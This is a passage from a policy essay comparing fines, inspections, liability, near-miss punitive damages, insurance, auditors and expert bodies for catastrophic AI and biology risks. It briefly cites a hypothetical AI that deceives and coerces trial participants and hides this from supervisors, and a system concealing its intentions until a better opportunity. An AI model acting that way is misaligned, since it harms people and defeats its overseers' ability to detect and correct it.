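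Multiplying the penalty does not work when the firm cannot pay the larger sum. In the earlier example, a firm with $20 billion can spend $300 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A penalty that applied only after the disaster would have to reach $60 billion, three times what the firm has, to make the precaution worth its cost. If an inspection were certain, a fine of just over $300 million for skipping the precaution would be enough, and the firm could easily pay it. The case for acting before a catastrophe therefore depends more on the firm's limited assets than on fairness between lucky and unlucky managers.

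In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure water. No radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the plant's owner $5.45 million, and the owner paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the regulator about its inspections. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The owner therefore lost far more from the shutdown than from the penalties, and it was still solvent when it bore these losses.

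### How large would the fine have to be?

Inspectors cannot check everything. If there is a 20 percent chance that they will catch the firm without its precaution, the fine F has to satisfy

0.2 × F > $300 million,

so it must exceed $1.5 billion. (The threat of being sued after a disaster already gives the firm some reason to act. Under strict liability, that threat is worth $100 million a year, so a fine just above $1 billion would do.) The firm could afford such a fine. In fact, with fines limited only by its $20 billion in assets, the chance of detection could fall to 1.5 percent before the threat became too weak.

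Actual AI laws cap fines at much lower amounts. The table shows the largest fine that a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue could face for one violation, and how likely detection would have to be for that fine to justify the $300 million precaution.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this firm | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
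| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 50 percent |

A European fine could reach $1.5 billion only for a company with revenue of at least $50 billion. If the chance of detection were 20 percent, California would need to find 1,500 separate violations to have the same effect, and New York about 500. The EU Act's higher limit of 7 percent applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to a developer's duty to reduce catastrophic risk.

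The American limits might still be high enough to enforce most of what those laws require, since publishing a document or sending in a report costs a company far less than $1 million. But critics could object that such penalties punish paperwork failures. SB 53 allows a fine for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The last of these comes closest to a duty to be safe, but the company writes the framework itself, so promising less may be the cheapest way to avoid a fine. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring companies to control the risk regardless of what they have written down, as the EU did.

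Orders can work where fines are too small. If a regulator stopped the firm in the table from selling its product for one month, the firm would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue. Its profit would fall by less, because it would also save some costs, but the threat is still far greater than anything in SB 53. Ordering the firm to install the precaution is simpler still, since the regulator does not have to work out how large a penalty would persuade the firm. But the regulator does have to know which precaution to order, and a mistaken halt to sales would be expensive for the firm and its customers.

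### What happened when inspectors came at random

There is good evidence that inspecting before harm occurs can work, at least for ordinary injuries. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, *Science*, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

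Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business. Because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random, this evidence is much more convincing than a comparison using the workplaces the agency thought were worst, which might have improved anyway.

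The study does not show how much of the improvement came from fines. Inspectors also identify hazards and order repairs, and a manager may fix a broken guard rail simply because someone pointed it out. Amelia Haviland and colleagues examined fines more directly in a 2012 study of Pennsylvania manufacturers. In workplaces with 20 to 250 employees, they found that injuries fell by around 19 to 24 percent a year after inspections that led to penalties, but found no such effect after inspections without them. This suggests that fines matter, although inspectors fine workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces may have had more room for improvement.

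Either result is hard to apply to catastrophes. Factories have enough cuts and falls each year for researchers to detect a 9 percent change, but catastrophes, such as laboratory escapes, are too rare to study this way.

### Can people sue over a risk?

American federal courts usually require an injury before they award money. The leading case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had marked 8,185 people's files with a warning that their names might match a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the other 6,332 could not claim damages, because the mere risk that somebody would see their files was not a concrete harm.

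The Court compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which would ordinarily be "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". The comparison is good partly because the police could still arrest the driver. The decision limits private claims for money in federal court. It doesn't prevent an agency from fining a company, and state courts can set their own rules about who may sue.

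A person at risk can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop the dangerous activity, if the threat is imminent and substantial enough. Injunctions make more sense than damages when the feared harm is a catastrophe, since no payment would make up for it. But the collider cases show that injunctions are hard to get when the danger is improbable and most experts dismiss it.

American courts come closest to compensating people for risk when they award the cost of medical monitoring. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), residents of a New Jersey town had drunk well water polluted by a landfill. The state's highest court let them recover about $8.2 million for regular medical checks, though most of them had no disease. It refused to compensate them for the increased risk itself, which nobody had been able to quantify. Ten years later, in a case about a railway worker covered in asbestos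 dust, the US Supreme Court declined to award a lump sum for monitoring under the federal law on railway injuries. It worried that tens of millions of people might have similar claims and that paying them would leave less for those who became ill. State courts remain divided over claims for medical monitoring.

Medical monitoring is useful when a disease develops slowly and early treatment helps. It is of little use after an engineered virus nearly escapes or an AI system nearly disables a power grid, because the danger has passed by the next day and doctors have nothing to look for.

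Some courts also award damages for a lost chance. Minnesota's highest court let patients sue a doctor whose late diagnosis had reduced their chance of recovery. The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this imposes liability for an uncertain outcome caused by the disease rather than the doctor. The objection would be stronger if the patients had been healthy, but they were already ill, so a court at least knew who had lost a chance of recovery and from what disease.

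### Is risk itself a harm?

Legal philosophers disagree about the question underlying these cases, which is whether exposure to risk is itself a harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argued that exposing people to a risk makes them worse off even if no injury follows. People value a lower chance of injury and will pay to live somewhere safer, so on her view, raising that chance takes something of value from them.

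Stephen Perry argued in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that being exposed to a risk is not in itself a harm. A statement about risk, he argued, describes how often harm follows in cases of a certain kind, or how much somebody knows. Neither changes how a particular person's life goes. If a stranger fires a gun near a sleeping man and misses, it is hard to say what the man has lost.

In *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990), Christopher Schroeder argued that people's liability should depend on the risk they create, because they can choose what they do but cannot fully control what comes of it. He avoided the question of what the victim has lost by starting from the person who creates the danger.

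Perry seems right about the sleeping man, but Schroeder's argument shows why the shooter should not escape liability. Finkelstein's best evidence is that everyone would object to a stranger playing Russian roulette with them, even if the chamber turned out to be empty. But that objection could mean that the stranger did something very wrong without making them worse off.

Treating risk as a harm would also make defendants pay twice for the same danger. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a 1 percent chance of an injury worth $100,000. If each could claim $1,000 for the risk, the factory would pay $1 million. About ten people would then be injured and claim another $1 million in total. To prevent this, courts would have to allow only one of the payments or subtract the first from the second.

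The dispute matters much less for fines than for lawsuits, because a fine does not compensate anyone. For global risks, lawsuits would be impractical even if Finkelstein were right. Suppose a company creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and a court values each life at $10 million, about what American regulators use. Each person could claim $10, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, although the total for eight billion people would be $80 billion. Someone has to act for all of them, normally a government.

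### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests using private lawsuits to reduce this risk through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a modest harm in a way that showed it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay, while it still had the money, for the catastrophe it had risked.

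His worked example is in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024). An AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was

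0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The $2 billion is the right amount only if such a lawsuit was certain. As with the defective bolts, if using the system had a 10 percent chance of leading to one, the award would have to be $20 billion for the company to expect to pay $2 billion. Weil accounts for this in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, saying that the liability should be spread over the cases in which the company can pay.

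So the scheme needs near misses to be fairly common. In the trillion-dollar example, let c be the yearly chance of a catastrophe and n the yearly chance of a near miss. The firm can pay $20 billion of the harm from a catastrophe, which leaves $980 billion unpaid. For damages D after near misses to cover that expected loss,

n × D = c × $980 billion.

D cannot be more than $20 billion, because that is all the firm has. Even with the largest possible award,

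n ÷ c = $980 billion ÷ $20 billion = 49,

so near misses must be at least 49 times as likely as catastrophes. With a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, there would have to be a 49 percent chance of a near miss, and a single one would take everything the firm owned.

The law does not have to charge the firm for the whole loss to get it to take the $300 million precaution. The precaution already saves the firm $100 million a year in expected liability for the catastrophe itself. If it also halves n, the chance of a near miss, it saves another $10 billion × n (half of n times the $20 billion award), which equals the missing $200 million when n is 2 percent. Near misses would need to be only twice as likely as catastrophes for the firm to take this precaution. The ratio of 49 matters for more expensive precautions, and for whether the firm should be in this business at all.

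Both calculations assume that the precaution reduces the probability of near misses and catastrophes by the same proportion. But a company might find a cheap way to prevent the small, visible accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore award more when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This is sensible, but it gives the jury another difficult quantity to estimate.

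### Could a court measure the risk?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a minor accident in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. The same failure might have allowed much larger spending. A court could perhaps estimate how much the agent might have spent, but it would find it far harder to determine whether the same weakness had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster.

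In Weil's drug-trial example, one expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.002 percent, which would make the award $20 million, while another might put it at 2 percent, which would make it $20 billion. Weil replies that any regulator also has to estimate the risk, if only implicitly, and has to do so earlier and with less evidence than a jury that has seen exactly how the system failed. Weil also argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they do not err systematically in one direction, because a company responds to what it expects to pay on average.

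The first answer is a good one. The second works less well when an award could exceed a company's assets, because bankruptcy limits how far high awards can offset low ones. Suppose the correct award is $15 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $25 billion. They are right on average, but the firm can pay only $20 billion of the larger award, so its expected payment is $12.5 billion.

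American law is also an obstacle, as Weil acknowledges. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. The ratio in the drug-trial example is 200 to one. A nine-to-one limit would cap the participants' punitive damages at $90 million, less than 5 percent of the amount Weil calculates.

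A more helpful precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith, unlike a developer who takes reasonable care and whose product still malfunctions. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice, but the constitutional limit on punitive damages would still apply.

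Near-miss damages would also give companies a strong reason to hide incidents. Suppose a near miss would cost a company $2 billion in damages, and that half of all hidden near misses are eventually discovered. A company that hides one expects to pay $1 billion. To make hiding as costly as reporting, the law would need to add a $2 billion penalty for concealment on top of the damages. If only one in five were discovered, the penalty would have to be $8 billion.

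Victims who know that an AI system harmed them can sue without the company's help, but many will not know. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) recommends disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers, which would help if outsiders could then report what a company had not disclosed. Ordinary fines also discourage companies from reporting accidents, but less so, because a regulator can fine a company for lacking a safeguard and still promise leniency to one that promptly reports an accident, whereas a victim suing for damages has no reason to be lenient.

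### Disasters that give no warning

Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his scheme fails if a risk is unlikely to produce near misses. If near misses were only as likely as catastrophes, the largest possible award would cover about 2 percent of the unpaid loss in the trillion-dollar example. A company would face only ordinary liability if there were no near misses.

Weil doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect this, but his example shows why it could happen. The system in the drug trial revealed itself over a fairly small matter. He suggests that it may have had narrow goals or a poor understanding of its situation, and that it could have done far more harm by hiding its intentions until it had a better opportunity. A more capable system might do that, so near misses could become rarer as systems become more dangerous. The scheme would then work least well when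 it was most needed.

There have been plenty of warning signs from AI systems, such as the break-ins of 2026. Few would have led to large awards, because under Weil's scheme a warning counts only if someone suffers a loss and sues. An escape that a company catches inside its own building may reveal just as much danger, but there is no plaintiff. A regulator with the power to fine companies for inadequate containment could still act.

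Weil would also require companies to carry more insurance as their systems become capable of greater harm. Companies would then pay for the risk from the first day of use, and an insurer that expected no warnings before a catastrophe would have to include the risk of the catastrophe itself in its premiums.

### Paying before anything happens

Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay a regular premium for harm that may never occur. The firm will spend money on safety if doing so lowers the premium by more than it costs, so the amount of cover matters. Weil believes that current policies go up to about $10 billion. For the firm with $20 billion in assets, that would raise the amount available after a disaster to $30 billion. Halving a 1 percent chance of losing $30 billion is worth $150 million a year, but the precaution costs $300 million a year. To justify that cost, the total available would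 have to reach $60 billion, which means $40 billion of cover, and the insurer would have to notice the precaution and lower the premium accordingly.

Nuclear power is the main precedent. Under the current version of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large American reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total unless Congress acts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that a cap on payments does not limit the possible damage.

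Japan did not cap its nuclear operators' liability. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen (more than $60 billion at recent exchange rates), about four times what the American system could collect. But the money came largely through public support, and the state had to rescue the plant's owner, so unlimited liability did not solve the problem of limited assets.

American nuclear companies share the cost of accidents, which gives them a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the institute. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and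 the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Cristian Trout proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, and developers' liability would be capped and insurance compulsory. He thinks insurers would inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because they would have a lot of their own money at stake. He also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, and thinks an outside insurer can partly correct that error.

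Trout and Weil disagree about the cap on liability. Weil argues that Price-Anderson leaves the public to bear the worst losses. That might be acceptable for reactors, which engineers know how to make safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. Trout replies that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway, so a cap well above those assets, with insurance up to the cap, is an improvement. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies more careful, and expects it would mostly lead them to do less. In the trillion-dollar example, the precaution would be worth $1 billion a year to the firm if $200 billion could be collected from it, so Trout's cap would be more than high enough. Weil's objection is stronger when the company should do less.

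Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government insure losses that no private insurer could cover and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. Trout argues that developers would learn more clearly from this fee which risks to reduce than from alternatives such as Weil's punitive damages. Developers would also pay the fee even if there had been no near miss. In the running example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it. Even badly wrong estimates could do some good, since the fee would need to be only 6 percent of the expected harm for the precaution to save the firm $300 million in fees. But the fee must fall when a company becomes safer, so a flat fee per developer would be useless.

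A company that posts a bond gets the money back if all goes well. American coal companies must post one before they start surface mining, and they recover it after restoring the land. Bonds suit damage that is predictable and confined to one place. A bond against a global catastrophe could be no larger than what the company could raise, and nobody could say when the danger was over and the money should be returned.

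Insurance does not always make companies more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and spread good practice, and others that charged too little to win customers or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that insurers are most useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, and only if governments design the insurance requirement carefully. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, and would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

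Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. The nuclear record is also limited evidence, because the insurers worked alongside a powerful regulator, the NRC, and it is hard to know what they would have achieved without it. Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

Laboratories have received less attention. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project proposed compulsory insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences. He argued, in a text reproduced in *Organization to push for mandatory liability insurance for dual-use research*, that universities would choose safer experiments when these were just as useful, and that insurers would learn to assess the dangers. He pointed out that the 2007 foot-and-mouth escape could have been much worse, since a 2001 outbreak had cost £8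 billion. The project judged that none of its proposals was feasible in Britain at the time.

Deciding who should buy the insurance policy would be harder now. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, one company may supply the AI model, another the biological material, and a third may run the experiment. Each knows something about the danger that the others do not. An infection can also cross borders, making it unclear which country's courts and which insurance policy would apply. Making one party solely liable, as Trout proposes for AI, would settle who buys the insurance but weaken the others' reasons to be careful.

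It is also unclear whether scientists would respond. Little is known about the incentives that liability creates in the life sciences or whether they change behaviour, according to *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research*, a May 2026 RAND report by Anderson, Epstein and colleagues. A university might pay the premium out of its general budget, in which case the person choosing between a dangerous experiment and a safer one would not pay for it.

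## Who should choose the tools, and how do they work together?

A government that makes a laboratory buy insurance will probably also inspect it, license it and require it to report accidents. These measures can strengthen or hinder one another.

### How one tool can weaken another

Suppose a country's laboratories have 100 near misses a year and report 80 of them. The regulator then introduces a heavy fine for every reported near miss. The laboratories become more careful and have only 50, but they report just ten. Reports have fallen by 87.5 percent although near misses have fallen by only 50 percent, and the regulator has 70 fewer reports to learn from. It would do better to fine laboratories for missing safeguards and for hiding accidents. Even then, an honest report will often reveal a missing safeguard and expose the laboratory to a fine, but if the feared accident is a catastrophe,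 the regulator usually gains more from the warning than from imposing the fine.

A permit can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue under state law over a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, because the FDA had approved the device before sale. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician keep the damages she had won after a drug injection led to the loss of her arm, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for medical devices but no such clause for drugs. A legislature that creates a permit for AI models or engineered organisms should therefore decide whether the permit protects its holder from lawsuits. If it does, the holder has less reason to act on dangers it discovers after approval.

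Bans can deprive regulators of information. Without the grant's reporting requirement, the US government could not have complained that EcoHealth was slow to report on its altered coronavirus. A laboratory that has lost its federal funding no longer has to report to the funding agency, and one that continues illegally will hide its work. A ban therefore needs a separate duty to declare existing stocks, with an amnesty for people who declare them by a deadline.

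Impact statements and permits work well together. The regulator can refuse a permit because of what a statement reveals, and it can also copy the statement's predictions into a permit. If a laboratory predicts that its air filters will fail no more than once a year, the permit can require it to report each failure and stop work after the second in a year. This gives the laboratory a reason to predict honestly.

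### When courts are hard to predict

Shavell showed that safety standards and liability often work best together when firms have limited assets or may escape a lawsuit. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to use both, which applies even to firms that could pay for all the harm they cause. Under negligence, a firm may not know in advance how much care the court will demand.

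The invented figures below show how this uncertainty can lead a firm to spend either more or less on care. An accident does $100 million of harm, and spending more on care makes it less likely.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's expected cost, slightly uncertain courts | Firm's expected cost, very uncertain courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $6 million | $6 million | $2.5 million |
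| $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | $3.5 million | $2.75 million |
| $3 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million | $3 million | $3.5 million |

Society does best if the firm spends $2 million on care. The slightly uncertain courts would always blame the firm if it spent $1 million, half the time if it spent $2 million, and never if it spent $3 million. The firm therefore spends $3 million to be safe from lawsuits, $1 million more than is best for society. The very uncertain courts would blame the firm 30 percent of the time if it spent $1 million, 25 percent if it spent $2 million, and 20 percent if it spent $3 million. Extra care then protects the firm so little in court that it spends only $1 million.

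A rule that requires firms to spend at least $2 million corrects underspending but not overspending. Regulation and liability are therefore complements when uncertainty makes firms careless. Kolstad and colleagues also found, as Shavell did, that the best standard is lower when liability also applies.

Court rulings will probably be hardest to predict for new technologies. No judge has settled how much care a developer owes the public while it trains a model that can break into computers. A regulator's published standard can guide judges as well as developers, which may be one of its more useful effects. But the firms in the paper can pay for the harm they cause, whereas a firm that risks a trillion-dollar disaster could not.

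### Five questions for choosing a tool

No single tool suits every technology, but a regulator can narrow the choice by asking five questions:

1. **How many actors are there?** A regulator can examine five companies closely. If there are thousands, it should look for a supplier that they all depend on.
2. **Can the regulator find them?** If not, it should start with registration.
3. **Can outsiders detect the activity?** Bans and fines work poorly when nobody can notice a breach.
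4. **Can anyone reverse the harm?** If so, the regulator can allow a trial and correct mistakes later. If not, the safeguards have to come first.
5. **Who knows most about the risk?** A regulator that understands the danger can prescribe the precaution. If the developer understands it better, the regulator should make the developer prove its case to independent reviewers. If nobody understands it, a moratorium with funded research may be the best choice.

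The table applies these questions to three invented cases.

| | Five large AI developers | 2,000 small biology laboratories | One state-run physics experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator find them? | Yes, because they need huge data centres | Many are hard to find, especially those without public money | Yes, unless the state keeps it secret |
| Can outsiders detect the activity? | They can see the data centres but not what runs in them | Rarely, though purchases leave records | Mostly through published plans |
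| Is the harm reversible? | Sometimes, while the model stays on the developer's computers | Not once a contagious germ has spread | Perhaps not |
| Who knows most? | The developers | The regulator knows the listed germs, and each laboratory knows its own practices | The scientists who want to run it |
| Main tools | Approval before large training runs and before release, resident inspectors, incident reports, large fines | Screening by DNA suppliers, simple registration, random visits, bans on a few experiments | Independent impact statement, approval by a body outside the sponsoring ministry, notice to other countries |
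| Weak tools | Detailed design standards | A full safety case for every project | Fines and compulsory insurance |

Suppose the regulator has 50 inspectors who can each make 20 thorough visits a year, or 1,000 between them. Using all of them, it could visit each AI developer 200 times a year, which amounts to having inspectors there permanently, or each biology laboratory once every two years. If the laboratories all bought their DNA from 20 suppliers, it could instead visit each supplier 50 times a year.

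Fines are a poor tool against the state-run experiment because the government would be paying itself. An order to stop would work better, but only if it came from someone the sponsoring ministry could not dismiss. The regulator should also review its choice of tools every year or two. If training a dangerous model became cheap enough for 500 companies, AI would more closely resemble the biology case, and a system designed for five developers would miss most of those companies.

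### Who sits on the expert body?

Wilson would leave such decisions to a body of scientists, lawyers, government officials, representatives of civil society and other experts. States would choose the members for their knowledge and to represent each region fairly. Some would have to be specialists in bioengineering, nanotechnology or AI. The civil society members would tell the others how much risk the public considers acceptable.

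He also wants the public to take part directly. A separate office would organise events such as conferences or town-hall meetings and pass on what people said. Before any major, non-urgent decision, the experts would have to invite and consider public comments. Outside groups could attend treaty meetings as observers, as they can under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, unless a third of its members object. These are sensible ways to collect objections, but the people who attend such meetings are rarely typical of the public. A randomly chosen panel of citizens would probably give a better picture of how much risk people accept.

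Under Wilson's proposal, states could overrule the experts by either a simple or a two-thirds majority. A low threshold makes the experts more accountable but easier to pressure. States could require a two-thirds majority to weaken a safeguard and a simple majority to strengthen one, since wrongly weakening a safeguard is more likely to be irreversible.

The experts could also propose changes to the treaty, such as adding a new technology, and these changes would bind every member once a majority agreed. Wilson bases this on the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, but the Protocol lets a majority tighten limits only on chemicals that are already listed. His proposal would let other countries bring a whole technology under control even if the country that leads in it objected, so that country might well refuse to join.

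Counting states is also only roughly democratic. The 129 least populous members of the United Nations make up two-thirds of its membership but have only about 8 percent of the world's people. Requiring the states in favor to represent a majority of the world's population as well would help, but it would give China and India much more influence.

Wilson would also regulate individual scientists, much as American bar associations regulate lawyers. Lawyers must normally report colleagues who commit serious misconduct, and he wants scientists to have a similar duty. Such a duty might have mattered in the case of He Jiankui, since several foreign scientists knew he planned to edit embryos.

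Wilson proposes specialist courts to settle disputes. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges consider, among other things, whether scientific evidence is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. Evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened will usually be weak on both criteria. The specialist courts could be national "science courts" or an international court that would hear complaints from citizens, as the European Court of Human Rights does. The judges would be lawyers who understand science. For some activities, the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable.

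A specialist court would have given the critics of the particle colliders a better hearing. It could also take over penalties from the expert body, so that the people who write the rules would not also decide who broke them. But the national courts would have to weigh even untestable minority scientific opinions, and Wilson does not explain how judges would tell a valid but neglected warning from a baseless one. Judges could at least check the safety report for mistakes and ask how bad the outcome would be if its main argument were wrong.

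### The regulator at Fukushima

An expert body with well-qualified members can still fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation for this reason.

Before the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the trade ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the accident, parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate. The commission reported in 2012 that the agency and TEPCO, the plant's owner, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Regulators had also told operators that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification.

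In 2008, TEPCO's own calculations showed that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above what the plant could withstand. The company built no new defences and did not give the agency that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

This could happen without bribery. Officials often retired into jobs in the industry, and the agency relied on the companies for expertise. Ordering a plant to close would also have embarrassed a ministry that had spent decades telling the public that nuclear power was safe.

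In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Japan set up a new nuclear regulator outside the trade ministry and restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024, the regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might lie underneath, the first time it had rejected a restart. Independence seems to have mattered, though the accident must also have made officials more cautious.

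A separate agency can still be too lenient. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no duty to promote nuclear power. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. In March, workers found a cavity in the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to limit the owner's financial losses.

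Wilson's expert body would face the same pressures. Many AI specialists work for a developer, used to, or hope to. Excluding all of them would leave a body that did not understand what it was regulating. It might be better to let specialists with a financial interest give evidence but not vote, and to bar voting members from industry jobs for a few years after they leave. Critics of an industry can have a stake too, since a campaigner or researcher who has built a career on a danger may find it hard to conclude that the danger is small.

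### Private auditors in California

No government had an expert body like Wilson's for AI in 2026, and California turned to private auditors. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of the state's two new laws, said the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026).

The law SB 813 took its final form on 9 September. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These bodies may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

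Earlier drafts would have given certified developers much more legal protection. One made certification a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A later one replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Either would have let private organisations sell legal protection to their own customers. Under the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This is much better, because the developer gets some credit for the audit but still has to worry about dangers the auditor missed.

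The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. The independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbid auditors to review their own work or to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. A firm also may not assign anyone who had a responsible role in the work under audit during the previous 12 months. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration.

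A draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted text does not. An auditor could therefore write a favorable report and immediately apply for a job at the company. The auditor gives the report to the company, and neither law requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the state.

Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. The California Assembly's analysts noted in July that the state had no such requirement, and SB 813 expressly avoids creating one, whereas Illinois will require audits from 2028. California has made rules for auditors without first ensuring that anyone will hire them. The register will also cost money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) puts the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

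*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence about what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. It reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

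California's ban on fees that depend on the result would not stop auditors from pleasing clients in order to be hired again. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would be a fairly cheap improvement. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, however, because judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can read internal logs, talk to staff and watch a training run. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

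The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long kept resident inspectors at each American nuclear power station. They work for the government, so the plant's owner cannot send them away, and the NRC has traditionally moved them after at most seven years to keep them from becoming too close to the staff. An evaluator invited by an AI company has neither protection unless the contract provides it. At a minimum, the contract should let the evaluator report a serious danger to the government without the company's permission and limit the company's right to end the arrangement early.

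On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a light approach that Trump called "self-policing".

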